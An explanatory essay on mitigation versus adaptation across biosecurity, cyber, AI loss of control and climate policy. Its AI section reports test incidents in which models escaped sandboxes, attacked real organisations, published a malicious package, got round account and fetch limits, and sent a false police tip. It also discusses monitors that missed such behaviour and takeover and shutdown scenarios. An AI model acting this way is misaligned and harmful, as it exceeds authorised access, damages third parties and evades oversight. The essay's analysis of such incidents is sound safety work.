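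Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a requested sequence comes from a dangerous pathogen and whether the customer has a good reason to want it. In Bernardi and colleagues' terms, this screening is societal adaptation because it leaves AI models unchanged, but like policing, it acts on the hazard. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group that screens voluntarily, say they represent about 80% of the world's commercial capacity. A determined customer will look for a supplier in the other 20%, so getting the last few suppliers to screen may reduce risk by more than their market share suggests.

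Cost does little to excuse the gap, since nonprofits offer free screening software. A 2024 US framework told federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen, but a presidential order in May 2025 called for officials to revise or replace it. A rule only for publicly funded buyers also doesn't cover private ones, and machines that let laboratories make their own DNA need built-in screening.

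Nucleic acid screening is one of the few biological defences that can improve as fast as a cyber defence, because a limited number of companies can install an update for everyone. Wittmann and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, found that AI could redesign proteins of concern so that some screening programs missed them. They worked with suppliers on an update that closed most of the gap. Gandhi and colleagues' *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* includes AI-assisted updates to screening among its long-term measures.

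Surveillance gives officials more time to prevent infections, which helps only if they act on the warning. Sampling a city's wastewater covers most of its residents without asking each one to take a test. If infections double every four days, noticing an outbreak when 1 person in 10,000 is infected, instead of 1 in 1,000, gains a little over three doublings, or about 13 days. Many programmes test only for diseases already on a list, so they could miss an unfamiliar one. Reading all the genetic material in a sample is more expensive but can reveal something new.

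Air filters work against airborne diseases that nobody has identified yet, and they also remove ordinary flu viruses and smoke. But installing them widely is expensive because there are so many rooms. Equipping a million classrooms at $500 each would cost $500 million, not including electricity, replacements, or filters in offices and public transport. A school can plug in a portable filter the day it arrives, but most buildings get better ventilation only during renovations.

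Stockpiles can cover everyone when officials know which disease to prepare for. The United States holds enough smallpox vaccine for its whole population. Stockpiling doesn't help against a disease that has no vaccine. For Covid-19, 326 days passed between the publication of the virus's genetic sequence and the first authorisation of a fully tested vaccine. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, wants to cut that to 100 days. A vaccine developed that quickly would still have to reach people. At the end of 2021, a year after Covid-19 vaccination began, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

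### Why protecting a population is slower

A software maker can copy a repair to a million computers at almost no cost, whereas a health service has to make and deliver a million doses, and people have to accept them. The software maker can also often reverse a faulty update, but a vaccine can't be removed from someone who has received it, so regulators rightly ask for more tests before approving one.

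Partial coverage also works differently for the two threats. If attackers choose targets at random, patching half of the sites protects half of them. With a contagious disease, the effect depends mostly on whether each infected person still infects more than one other on average. Suppose each infects 3 others at the start. Better air filtration cuts transmission by 30%, masks by 20%, and a vaccine given to 60% of people by 42%. None of these stops the epidemic alone. Filtration and vaccination together reduce the number each person infects to about 1.2 (3 × 0.7 × 0.58), so infections keep growing, though more slowly. Adding masks brings it just below 1, and the epidemic shrinks.

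Near that limit, each of the three measures makes the others more useful, so a ministry that judged them separately might reject all of them. If cases double every four days, they have time to double 25 times during a 100-day wait for a vaccine, which is far more than enough to reach everyone. Filters, masks and early warning have to slow the epidemic first, or even a very fast vaccine will arrive too late.

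AI models that help design proteins could shorten the search for a vaccine or treatment, but they won't shorten clinical trials or the delivery of doses nearly as much. Attackers could therefore benefit from better models before defenders do. This is one reason to take seriously the study that Bengio and colleagues cite, which found biological attack easier than defence.

### Which mix suits each risk

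For cyberattacks, the cheap measures that work fastest are basic precautions and quicker installation of patches. Restricting access to a model takes effect even sooner, but GLM-5.3 ended much of Mythos Preview's exclusivity in under five months. In one comparison, GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to Donweb's Spanish-language article *GLM-5.3* (2026). The best mix is therefore a short restriction with early access for defenders, with most of the money going to the people who write and install patches. Developers should probably not release a model with a large new cyber capability to everyone on the first day.

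Data on attacks and patching could change this conclusion. By 6 October nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, but it had been available for less than six weeks, and victims often can't tell which model an attacker used. If successful attacks rose sharply among organisations that installed patches promptly, faster patching would look less promising and longer restrictions more valuable. The same would be true if hospitals and power companies still needed months to install patches after receiving money and help. If attacks stayed rare while open-weight models kept improving, there would be little reason to delay the next release for long.

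For biological weapons, screening DNA orders is the best candidate for immediate action, because a modest number of suppliers can reduce the hazard for everyone. Developers should also keep strict safeguards on the narrow range of help that could lead to mass deaths. Few ordinary users need such help, so these safeguards burden them less than a broad limit on cybersecurity questions would. Developers should not publish the weights of a model that crosses the higher threshold. Governments should start work on surveillance, filtration and vaccines now, because that work would take longer than a restriction of a year or two would last.

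A larger trial with 2026 models would provide the most useful new evidence. If people with some laboratory training gained nothing from AI, the case for restricting biological help would be weaker. A large gain would strengthen that case for models that are still private, but for models that people have already downloaded, it would be a reason to spend more on controlling materials. Good evidence that filtration or rapid vaccines could keep the number of new infections per case below 1 would also justify relying less on restriction, but only in countries that had already installed the filters and could deliver the doses.

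## Does the division still work when the AI system itself causes the harm?

The division still helps people find protective measures when an AI system itself causes harm, but they can no longer assess hazard, exposure and vulnerability separately. A capable AI agent may extend its own reach, search for weaknesses and get around limits on what it can do. Several models did some of this in 2026, when they broke into real organisations' computers during tests. Loss of control could also come slowly, through ordinary use of AI, without any single harmful act to prevent. Some researchers think that lowering exposure and vulnerability would achieve nothing against a system far more capable than people, and that only restricting such a system would help.

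### How an AI agent can change all three factors

Criminals, unlike earthquakes, look for weak targets. When they use an AI model, an official can still consider the model separately from their choice of target, and deal with the criminals through policing. But an AI agent working unsupervised both supplies the dangerous skill and chooses where to use it.

Better capabilities can therefore raise all three factors together. Suppose a misbehaving agent can reach 100 computers and break into 2% of them, or 2 computers. Its successor misbehaves just as often but can reach 300 computers and break into 6% of them, or 18. An assessor who measured only how often the agents misbehave would report no change, although the harm from each case was nine times as great.

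Many AI accidents don't have this problem. A medical assistant that recommends wrong doses does not seek out frailer patients, so an assessor can count the patients and check their health in the usual way. The difficulty arises with agents that can take many steps unaided and get past barriers.

### Four break-ins during tests

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a sealed test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. The models then got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. In response, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three cases of Claude models breaking into real organisations, which it described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In September Anthropic added a fourth case, from January.

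All four happened during *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. They were not told which systems they could attack. They also ran without the safeguards on Anthropic's public products, because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do.

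In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. The model recognised that the company was real and carried on. In another exercise, a research model scanned about 9,000 targets before breaking into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was unrelated to the exercise. In the January case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

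Claude Mythos 5 went furthest, publishing a malicious software package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install components. It needed an email address to open an account and a phone number to get the email address. It looked for money to pay for a phone number and, when that failed, found a free email service that didn't require a phone number. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of them belonged to a security company that scans new packages, and the model used login details from that system to get into the company's database.

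| | What contributed to the harm | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| **Hazard** | Models skilled at hacking, which mostly kept going despite signs that their targets were real | Better training, safeguards, clear limits in the instructions |
| **Exposure** | An open connection to the internet and the systems on it | A sealed test environment |
| **Vulnerability** | Weak passwords, services that required no login, a debugging page open to the public | Ordinary security precautions |
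| **Coping capacity** | The two victims that Anthropic could reach had not noticed, but PyPI's security systems removed the package | Monitoring that detects and stops attacks |

### Closing the connection

Separating the factors shows why isolating the tests deserved priority. Anthropic and its testing partner could seal a test environment within days, and Anthropic believes the incidents would not have occurred if they had done so beforehand. Anthropic can't improve the passwords of every organisation on the internet, and nobody yet knows how to train a model that never misbehaves.

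Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the changes. Cybersecurity tests now have no internet access by default, and testers should confirm this before each test. They should also check that the exercise has a solution, because an agent given an impossible task is more likely to look for a solution elsewhere. The instructions should forbid the model to use the internet rather than say it has no access, because models that were falsely told this had a reason to treat real systems as simulated.

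More cases followed in October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended action on real websites, all with minimal impact. In one kind, Claude used link-shortening services to get around an exposure measure, the limits in its tool for fetching web pages. In another case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide during a test that had it invent and perform tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Because the pages were chosen at random, nobody had decided whom the test might affect.

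Anthropic then cut live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. This lowers exposure immediately, whatever the models do, but it also makes the tests less realistic. Customers' agents will still use the internet, so a tendency that causes no harm in a sealed test may first appear in a customer's business.

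### Where the three factors misled

Anthropic and its partner both thought exposure during the exercises was zero. If the factors multiply, zero exposure makes the risk zero however dangerous the model is, so there is little reason to take other precautions. Anthropic later wrote that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense". Only six of the 141,006 runs in the first review (about one in 23,500) led to a break-in, but those six harmed three organisations.

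An assessor should therefore replace the zero with the probability that the barrier fails. For an ordinary accident, the assessor could estimate that probability from past mistakes in setting up tests. With a capable agent, the probability also depends on the agent. In the OpenAI case, the models broke through a barrier that was supposed to hold. The estimate therefore has to change with every new model, even if the test environment stays the same.

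The first explanation of the incidents also gave too much weight to one factor. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. In September, it concluded that the models had also shown two forms of misalignment. One was *biased reasoning*, in which they interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. The other was *recklessness*, a willingness to do harm to complete the task.

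Anthropic changed its view partly because of experiments in which it restarted the models from points in the original records and edited the evidence they saw. Stronger signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its behaviour changed little, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model, which had stopped by itself in the real incident, continued its attack in most reruns, so it may have stopped the first time by luck. Opus 4.7 was more responsive to the evidence and attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

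The harm required both the open connection and the models' behaviour, so finding a fault in one did not rule out a fault in the other. The behaviour still matters because sealing a test off from the internet helps only when the model doesn't need access. In a separate test, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions there too. In Anthropic's simulation of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The hazard was considerably lower in the newer models, but still too high to rely on good behaviour alone.

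The three factors also leave out failures of monitoring. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards and looks for sabotage or recklessness. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic found no sign that the model was trying to hide anything, and its new monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour. But a hazard that can weaken the response to it is hard to describe without including response as a fourth factor, as Simpson and colleagues did for climate risk.

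### Losing control slowly

People could also lose control without any break-in. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and government even if AI improves only gradually and no AI system seeks power.

Their argument begins with why institutions serve people today. People steer institutions deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy. But institutions also need people's work. About 60% of US economic output pays for labour, and consumer spending equals about 70% of output, so businesses depend on people as workers and customers. If AI did most of the work, people would lose their main source of income and much of their influence as customers. A government that relied on taxes from AI profits would also have less reason to ensure its citizens were represented.

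Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons why people might not stop this. A company that insists on close human oversight may lose business to one that lets AI decide. Companies and workers may stop investing in skills that they expect AI to replace, leaving fewer people who could take the work back. Companies that profit from AI can also spend some of that money to influence laws and public opinion, which makes the process harder to slow down.

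Ordinary decisions to adopt AI then increase exposure and reduce the capacity to respond. Suppose a hospital gives out 1,000 doses of medicine a day and has ten pharmacists, who can each check 100. It introduces a reliable AI assistant and lets eight pharmacists go over the next five years. The number of doses exposed to a failure of the assistant rises from 0 to 1,000 a day, while the number that pharmacists could check falls from 1,000 to 200. If other hospitals have done the same, there will be few pharmacists to borrow in an emergency. An assessor who tracked only the assistant's error rate might miss these changes and report an improvement.

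It is hard to find a capability to restrict in this case, because each AI system may be doing what its users want. Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning individual systems isn't sufficient, and that nobody has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process. They call for research on measuring people's loss of influence and protecting what remains. A hospital could keep its ten pharmacists, but it would bear a cost that its competitors avoid. A rule requiring every hospital to be able to check a certain share of doses by hand would remove that disadvantage.

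The pressures described in this argument are real, but it does not follow that they will prevail. The most extreme outcomes depend on AI replacing people in nearly all work. Even then, people might keep their votes and property without working, as retired people do now, although retired people live in a society that still needs workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to adopt AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous, which would leave more time to notice a problem.

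Anthropic's experience supports both sides. In April 2026 the company decided that its exposure was growing faster than its defences, partly because its internal use of AI agents had outgrown its methods for controlling access. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. An organisation can therefore correct course when it notices it has become too exposed. But Anthropic could do this because it still employed people with the right skills, and Kulveit and colleagues expect organisations to have fewer such people as AI takes over more work.

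### Preparing for an emergency shutdown

Most research on loss of control is about preventing it. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) asks what to do if prevention fails. The paper's framework uses the *International AI Safety Report 2026* definition of loss of control, which covers cases where nobody controls an AI system any longer and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible.

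Gruetzemacher divides the extremely costly cases by cause. Some are accidental, as when many AI systems react to one another faster than people can follow. These need *circuit breakers*, automatic cut-offs like those that halt stock trading during a steep fall. Others are adversarial: an AI system deliberately undermines human control. These need steps of increasing severity, from isolating one system to shutting down data centres and networks and, as a last resort, the power supply. People would then have to remove the threat before restoring services, because the system might have hidden dormant copies of itself on consumer devices.

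Gruetzemacher proposes two forms of resilience. The first preserves the ability to regain control. For example, robots could stop working unless equipment under human control regularly renewed their authorisation, and power stations could have physical switches that no software can override. The second prepares society for the damage an emergency shutdown would cause. Cutting off power or networks could interrupt supplies of food, water and medicine for billions of people. Researchers have studied how to feed people after such a catastrophe, but according to Gruetzemacher no government has acted on their work.

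The second form can lower AI risk without changing the AI system. Suppose shutting down a country's networks would cost $200 billion and would certainly prevent a catastrophe costing $1,000 billion. A government that compares expected costs would order the shutdown only if it put the chance of catastrophe above 20%. If stocks of food and medicine and a backup communications system reduced the shutdown's cost to $50 billion, the threshold would fall to 5%. The government could then act earlier, on weaker evidence. These preparations would also help after a solar storm or a large cyberattack, so much of the money would be well spent even if nobody ever lost control of an AI system.

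Gruetzemacher also hopes that credible plans would deter an AI system from trying to take control. This hope is more speculative, because it assumes that the system would weigh its chances of success much as a cautious person would. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that a system expecting its developer to replace it soon might take large risks.

The framework deliberately leaves out how people would detect and confirm a loss of control. That is a serious gap, since Anthropic did not discover the January break-in until August. A government can't begin an escalating response to something it hasn't noticed, and a circuit breaker can't trip without a measurable sign of trouble. Gruetzemacher also leaves international coordination for later work, though no single government could control a system that had spread across several countries.

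Slow loss of control fits the framework least well. Gruetzemacher classes it as accidental, which suggests using circuit breakers, but these work best when something changes suddenly. In the hypothetical hospital, no single day looks like an emergency. By the time somebody wanted to switch the assistant off, only two pharmacists would be left to do its work. A rule to preserve pharmacists' skills would have to take effect years earlier.

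### When no defence may be enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think planning of this kind would fail against the most dangerous systems. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, and calls for an international halt to stop anyone from building one. On their view, everyone would be exposed and completely vulnerable whatever society did, so society could lower the risk only by reducing the hazard. Hendrycks and Mazeika's suggestion that the ability to cope might be zero has a similar implication. Even Toner, who prefers adaptation to long-lasting restrictions on misuse, doubts that adaptation would work against loss of control.

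The view does not depend on predicting how the AI system would win, just as a beginner at chess can be confident of losing to a grandmaster without knowing which moves the grandmaster will make. Defenders would have to block every route the system could take, including routes nobody has thought of, while the system would need only one. They also couldn't test their defences against a superintelligence before one existed, and if the defences failed, there might be no second attempt.

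One reply is that even a superintelligence could not escape some physical and mathematical constraints. Gruetzemacher draws on researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, who propose building defences on these constraints. For example, software can't operate a power station switch that only a person can move by hand. The AI system would have to rely on less certain methods, such as persuading the person at the switch, and might reveal itself in the attempt.

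The physical part of this reply is more convincing than the mathematical part. Most encryption is secure only because nobody has found a fast way to break it, and Claude's attack on the signature method HAWK showed how suddenly that can change. A defence that relies on such a method could fail without warning. Unplugging a cable doesn't depend on an unproved assumption, but a society that has connected its hospitals, factories and power grid to AI can't unplug everything, and people can still be persuaded.

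Another reply is that many incidents would involve dangerous systems that good defences could stop. Suppose the chance of losing control is 10%, divided equally between these systems and systems that nothing could stop. Defences that halved the risk from the first kind and left the second unchanged would reduce the total to 7.5%. They would be worthless only if nearly all the risk came from the second kind. The Claude models that carried out the break-ins were of the first kind, since they used basic techniques and PyPI's ordinary security systems removed the malicious package.

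Restriction also needs some resilience to work. To enforce an international halt, governments would have to detect violations and shut down the data centres involved. A country whose hospitals and food supply could manage without those data centres could more easily agree to a halt and enforce it. The second form of resilience would then strengthen Carlsmith's "brakes" instead of competing with them.

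These replies justify preparing for a loss of control, but they don't show that building a superintelligence would be safe. Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares could reasonably worry that leaders would trust the shutdown plan and allow a system they would otherwise have stopped. A government could reduce that danger by paying for the defences but deciding whether to allow such a system as if every defence would fail.

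## How did climate policy balance mitigation and adaptation?

Climate policy focused on mitigation for most of its first two decades. Governments have since given adaptation equal status in their agreements, but much less money. Many early supporters of emission cuts feared that people who expected to adapt would stop trying to prevent climate change, just as someone might fear that a shutdown plan would make leaders careless about AI. Experiments have found little sign of this effect in public opinion. Lack of funding has been a bigger obstacle, because a sea wall, for example, earns no revenue and protects only the people behind it.

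### Emissions first

Governments adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in 1992. Its objective is to stabilise greenhouse gases in the atmosphere at a level that prevents dangerous human interference with the climate. The convention also requires countries to plan for adaptation, and rich countries to help especially vulnerable ones pay for it. But its only numerical aim for industrialised countries was to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000.

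The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emission targets for industrialised countries. Governments agreed in 2001 to create an Adaptation Fund under the protocol, and financed it partly through a 2% levy on the credits that emission-cutting projects in developing countries earned. The fund's income fell when the price of those credits fell.

Pielke (2005), in *Misdefining ‘‘climate change’’*, argues that the convention's definition of climate change created a bias against adaptation policies. The definition covers only change that people cause by altering the atmosphere, and excludes natural variation. Suppose a sea wall would cost $3 million a year and prevent $10 million of storm damage a year, of which only $1 million is due to human-caused warming. The wall is a good investment for the town, but it looks like a bad one to an international fund that counts only the $1 million.

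In his 1992 book *Earth in the Balance*, Al Gore, who became US vice-president the following year, called the belief that people can adapt to almost anything "a kind of laziness". Critics of adaptation had reason to worry, since a government that didn't want to cut emissions could promise to adapt later. But they overlooked the people who already lived with floods and droughts, and the warming that past emissions had made unavoidable.

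### Adaptation returns

In *Lifting the taboo on adaptation*, Pielke, Prins, Rayner and Sarewitz (2007) argued that the taboo on adaptation was no longer tenable, for three reasons. Emission cuts take decades to affect the climate. Vulnerability was growing for reasons unrelated to emissions, such as building on coasts. The countries likely to suffer most were asking for help.

One of their examples was flooding around Manila Bay in the Philippines. The sea was rising by 1 to 3 millimetres a year, while groundwater pumping was lowering the land by several centimetres a year or more. Cutting emissions alone would have left most of the growing flood risk in place. The example is convincing for Manila, but it has little bearing on places where warming itself is the main problem, such as coral reefs.

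Gore also changed his mind about adaptation. In *Al Gore Comes Around on Adaptation*, Pielke quotes him telling *The Economist* that he used to think it "subtracted from our efforts on prevention", but that poor countries were vulnerable and needed help.

At Cancún in 2010, governments agreed that adaptation must have the same priority as mitigation. They set up a committee to advise on adaptation and a process for poor countries to write national adaptation plans. They also established the Green Climate Fund, which later decided to aim to split its funding equally between mitigation and adaptation.

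Article 7 of the 2015 Paris Agreement set a global goal of improving adaptive capacity, strengthening resilience and reducing vulnerability. It also recognises that more mitigation can reduce the need for adaptation. The agreement's mitigation goal is to hold warming well below 2°C and try to limit it to 1.5°C, which scientists can check by measuring temperatures. But there was no agreed way to measure the adaptation goal, so it was hard to show that a government had missed it.

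### Paying for the damage that remains

*Loss and damage* is harm from climate change that neither mitigation nor adaptation has prevented. Small island states began asking for a way to share these costs in the early 1990s. Rich countries resisted because they feared claims for compensation. The Paris Agreement recognises loss and damage in a separate article, but the accompanying decision rules out using that article as a basis for liability.

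Governments agreed to create a loss and damage fund in 2022 and brought it into operation a year later, but its payments remain small. In July 2026 the fund had $250 million available against requests for up to $3 billion, according to Eco-Business' *Loss and damage fund faces US$2.8bn gap as first projects move ahead*. Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock* reports that by November 119 developing countries had submitted 176 requests for a total of about $2.8 billion. The average request was about $16 million, which is little after a major disaster.

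### Belém and Antalya

At COP30, the convention's 2025 annual conference in Belém, Brazil, members called for adaptation finance to triple by 2035. The poorest countries, supported by small island states and the African group, had wanted a 2030 deadline, according to Carbon Brief's *Why COP30's tripling adaptation finance target is less ambitious than it seems*. The advocacy group Third World Network describes "vehement opposition" from developed countries from the start.

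MACC Hub's *COP30 outcome* points out that the agreed text also does not specify which figure to triple. Tripling the roughly $28 billion that countries received in 2024 would give about $85 billion, while tripling the $40 billion that governments had promised for 2025 would give $120 billion. The difference of about $35 billion a year is more than countries received in 2024.

Ten years after the Paris Agreement, COP30 also adopted 59 indicators for the global goal on adaptation, covering subjects such as water, farming and health. A group of 78 independent experts had worked on a longer list, but negotiators cut and changed it in the final days. The research organisation WRI calls the outcome mixed. The COP30 presidency describes the indicators as voluntary and non-prescriptive.

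COP31 in Antalya, Turkey, made little further progress in November 2026. The African group wanted a separate agenda item on tripling adaptation finance, but the talks opened without one (Mutsila, *SA’s triple adaptation fails to make COP31 agenda*, 2026). Negotiators dropped the $120 billion figure from a draft of the main political agreement (Eco-Business, *COP31 draft retains adaptation finance pledge*). The agreement itself failed after the EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected it because it lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance (Carbon Brief, *COP31*, 2026).

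Accounts differ on which countries were to blame. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), writing for Third World Network in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, say that many developing countries were willing to accept the text despite its weakness on adaptation finance, and that the EU's demands on fossil fuels prevented a deal. The EU said it could not support a text that did not acknowledge the role of fossil fuels. Either way, a dispute over mitigation prevented an agreement that also covered adaptation. The loss for adaptation was probably modest, because the draft no longer included a figure for adaptation finance.

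Countries did adopt some separate decisions. The Adaptation Fund will stop serving the Kyoto Protocol and serve only the Paris Agreement, and a technical task force will improve the 59 indicators after countries try them out.

### How a model chooses between the two

Economists study the balance with *integrated assessment models*, which connect a simplified economy to a simplified climate. In these models, emissions cause warming and warming damages the economy. Economists use them to look for the policy that leaves people best off over time. The damage estimates in DICE, the best-known of these models, were based on the assumption that people would adapt as well as possible, so users could vary the amount of mitigation but not the amount of adaptation.

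de Bruin, Dellink and Tol (2009), in *AD-DICE*, separated the two. Their model starts with *gross damage*, the harm that warming would do if nobody adapted. In every ten-year period it then chooses P, the share of gross damage that adaptation prevents:

Remaining damage = gross damage × (1 − P)

Cost of adaptation = 0.115 × P^3.6

All three amounts are shares of the world's economic output. The exponent of 3.6 means that the cheapest measures come first and each further step costs more.

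At 2.3°C of warming, the model's equations give gross damage of about 1.9% of output. Preventing 30% of that damage costs 0.15% of output and reduces the total loss, including that cost, to about 1.5%. Preventing 60% would cost about twelve times as much, or 1.8% of output, which is nearly as much as the gross damage. Full adaptation is therefore never optimal in the model, which always leaves some damage for mitigation to prevent.

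In the best policy that de Bruin and colleagues found, adaptation prevents between 9% and 45% of gross damage, depending on the period, and 33% on average. These figures depend heavily on the model's assumptions. Based on earlier studies, the researchers required adaptation to prevent at least 30% of gross damage when carbon dioxide had doubled, and the fitted equations give almost exactly that minimum. The 33% is therefore better read as a summary of what those studies assumed than as an independent finding.

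In these results, adaptation accounts for most of the avoided damage until about 2100, and mitigation accounts for most of it afterwards. Adaptation alone would leave people better off than mitigation alone. Using both is best, even though each reduces the benefit of the other, because a moderate amount of each is cheaper than a large amount of one.

### Why timing and the discount rate matter

Mitigation brings benefits slowly because carbon dioxide stays in the air for a long time and the oceans take decades to warm. De Bruin and colleagues found that people would feel few of these benefits in the first 60 years. Adaptations such as installing an air conditioner or planting a different crop help within the year.

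The comparison therefore depends on the *discount rate*, the yearly rate at which a model reduces the weight of future benefits. At a constant rate of 3% a year, preventing $100 of damage a century from now is worth about $5 today. At 1.5% it is worth about $23, and at 4.5% only about $1. De Bruin and colleagues tested a rate that starts at 3% and declines over time, along with rates half as high and one and a half times as high. The best policy shifted towards adaptation at the higher rate and towards mitigation at the lower one.

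Measurement can't fully settle which discount rate is right, because the choice depends partly on how much people today should care about people who aren't born yet. Politicians may look ahead even less than a high discount rate implies. De Bruin and colleagues warn that short-sighted governments could spend too much on adaptation and too little on mitigation. A follow-up paper, *How Harmful are Adaptation Restrictions* (de Bruin and Dellink, 2009), found that substantial overspending on adaptation can be very harmful because the costs of adaptation rise steeply.

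AD-DICE makes simplifications that could change the answer. It treats the world as one region, so it can't show a rich country causing damage that a poor one has to adapt to. It ignores uncertainty and irreversible changes, such as the collapse of an ice sheet. It also assumes that the benefits of adaptation come in the same decade as the spending, which is true of air conditioning but not of a sea wall that lasts a century.

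AD-WITCH deals with some of these gaps. Its creators describe it in Bosello, Carraro and De Cian (2009), in *An Analysis of Adaptation as a Response to Climate Change*. The model divides the world into regions that can either cooperate or pursue their own interests, and it includes three kinds of adaptation:

- *Anticipatory adaptation* builds up protection in advance, such as sea walls.
- *Reactive adaptation* deals with damage as it occurs, for example by treating more cases of malaria.
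- Research improves the methods available later, as when scientists breed crops that tolerate drought.

Bosello and colleagues also found that combining mitigation and adaptation works better than either alone. Spending on mitigation has to start early because its effects are slow, while most spending on adaptation can wait until damage grows. AD-DICE's finding that adaptation comes first concerns when the benefits arrive, so a government could accept both results by cutting emissions now for the sake of the next century and paying for adaptation as it is needed.

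Cooperation also changes the balance between mitigation and adaptation. A region that acts alone pays the full cost of its emission cuts but gets only part of the benefit, so it cuts little and relies more on adaptation. Heavy spending on adaptation may therefore be a sign that countries have failed to cooperate, even if each is making a sensible choice.

### Needs and flows

Both models assume that somebody pays for the adaptation that is worth having. In practice, developing countries receive about a tenth of what they are likely to need. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) publishes an annual *Adaptation Gap Report*, and Global Issues' *‘The world is not ready’* (2026) gives the latest figures:

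| | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| Developing countries' estimated needs by 2035 | $305 billion |
| International public finance for adaptation in 2024 | $28.2–31.7 billion |
| Goal for 2025, set in 2021 | $40 billion |
| Goal for 2035, set in 2025 | $85–120 billion, depending on what countries triple |

Funding grew by only about $1 billion between 2023 and 2024. At that rate, it would take more than 50 years to reach even $85 billion. UNEP thinks the 2025 goal is still within reach, mainly because development banks probably lent much more that year. Meeting the 2035 goal would cover 20% to 29% of needs after inflation. UNEP's figures imply that inflation would reduce the money's value by about a quarter.

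The estimate of needs is uncertain too. It leaves out what private companies will have to spend on their own adaptation, and including that could double it. The previous year's report put needs at more than $310 billion, according to the UNEP Copenhagen Climate Centre's *Slow climate adaptation threatening lives and economies* (2025). Such estimates also depend on how much damage countries are willing to accept. But current funding would be enough only if needs were about 90% lower than UNEP estimates.

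Adaptation's share of climate finance depends on which spending is counted. According to the OECD, 28% of the climate finance that rich countries provided and mobilised for developing countries in 2022 went to adaptation and 60% to mitigation. The Climate Policy Initiative, a research organisation, counted public and private climate spending worldwide for 2021 and 2022 and found that only about 5% went to adaptation. The second figure is lower mainly because it includes private investment in solar farms, electric cars and other products that people buy anyway. It also leaves out some adaptation, since a farmer who plants a hardier crop doesn't usually report it as climate spending.

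In 2024, developed countries agreed to provide at least $300 billion a year by 2035, without guaranteeing any particular amount for adaptation. IISD, a research institute, notes that the total covers both mitigation and adaptation. Even if developed countries spent all of it on adaptation, it would fall slightly short of UNEP's estimate of adaptation needs.

### Why adaptation attracts less money

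A tonne of carbon dioxide causes the same warming wherever it is emitted, so a German taxpayer who helps to replace a coal plant in Indonesia gets a small benefit at home. The same taxpayer gets almost no direct benefit from helping to build a cyclone shelter in Bangladesh. Rich countries therefore have a selfish reason to pay for mitigation abroad, but their reasons to pay for adaptation there are mostly generosity or a sense of responsibility.

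Private investors have even less reason to pay for adaptation. A bank can lend against a solar farm's future electricity sales, but a cyclone shelter can save thousands of lives without earning any income. A cyclone in 1970 killed at least 300,000 people in what is now Bangladesh, while Cyclone Sidr killed several thousand in 2007, after the country had built shelters and a warning system. The storms differed in other ways, but the shelters and warnings clearly saved many lives.

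This explanation seems to get local incentives backwards. If adaptation benefits the place that pays for it, countries should be keener to adapt than to cut emissions, and rich ones often are. The Netherlands has paid for its own flood defences for centuries without needing a treaty. But many of the places with the most to gain from adaptation have little money and pay high interest on loans.

International grants can also replace local spending on adaptation. *International Cooperation on Climate Change Adaptation from an Economic Perspective* (de Bruin, Dellink and Tol) found that under ideal conditions they replace it entirely. A country that had already planned to build the right number of sea walls would use a grant to build the same walls and spend its own money on something else. But if a country couldn't afford the walls, they may get built only if it receives a grant. This is a good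 reason to give the money to the poorest countries first.

UNEP blames weak institutions, as well as a lack of money, for slow progress on adaptation. Some governments have plans but too few engineers and officials to carry them out.

### Does adaptation weaken support for emission cuts?

Researchers can test Gore's original worry that adaptation makes people complacent. If he was right, people who have just learned about adaptation should be less willing to support emission cuts.

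In *Impacts of adaptation and responsibility framings on attitudes towards climate change mitigation*, Howell, Capstick and Whitmarsh (2016) tested whether reading about adaptation made people in Britain less favourable towards mitigation. They randomly assigned 800 people to read one of four texts, each about either adaptation or mitigation by either individuals or the government. On average, people who read about adaptation were no less favourable towards mitigation than the others. However, adaptation seemed to engage people who had not been very worried about climate change, while mitigation appealed more to those who were already concerned.

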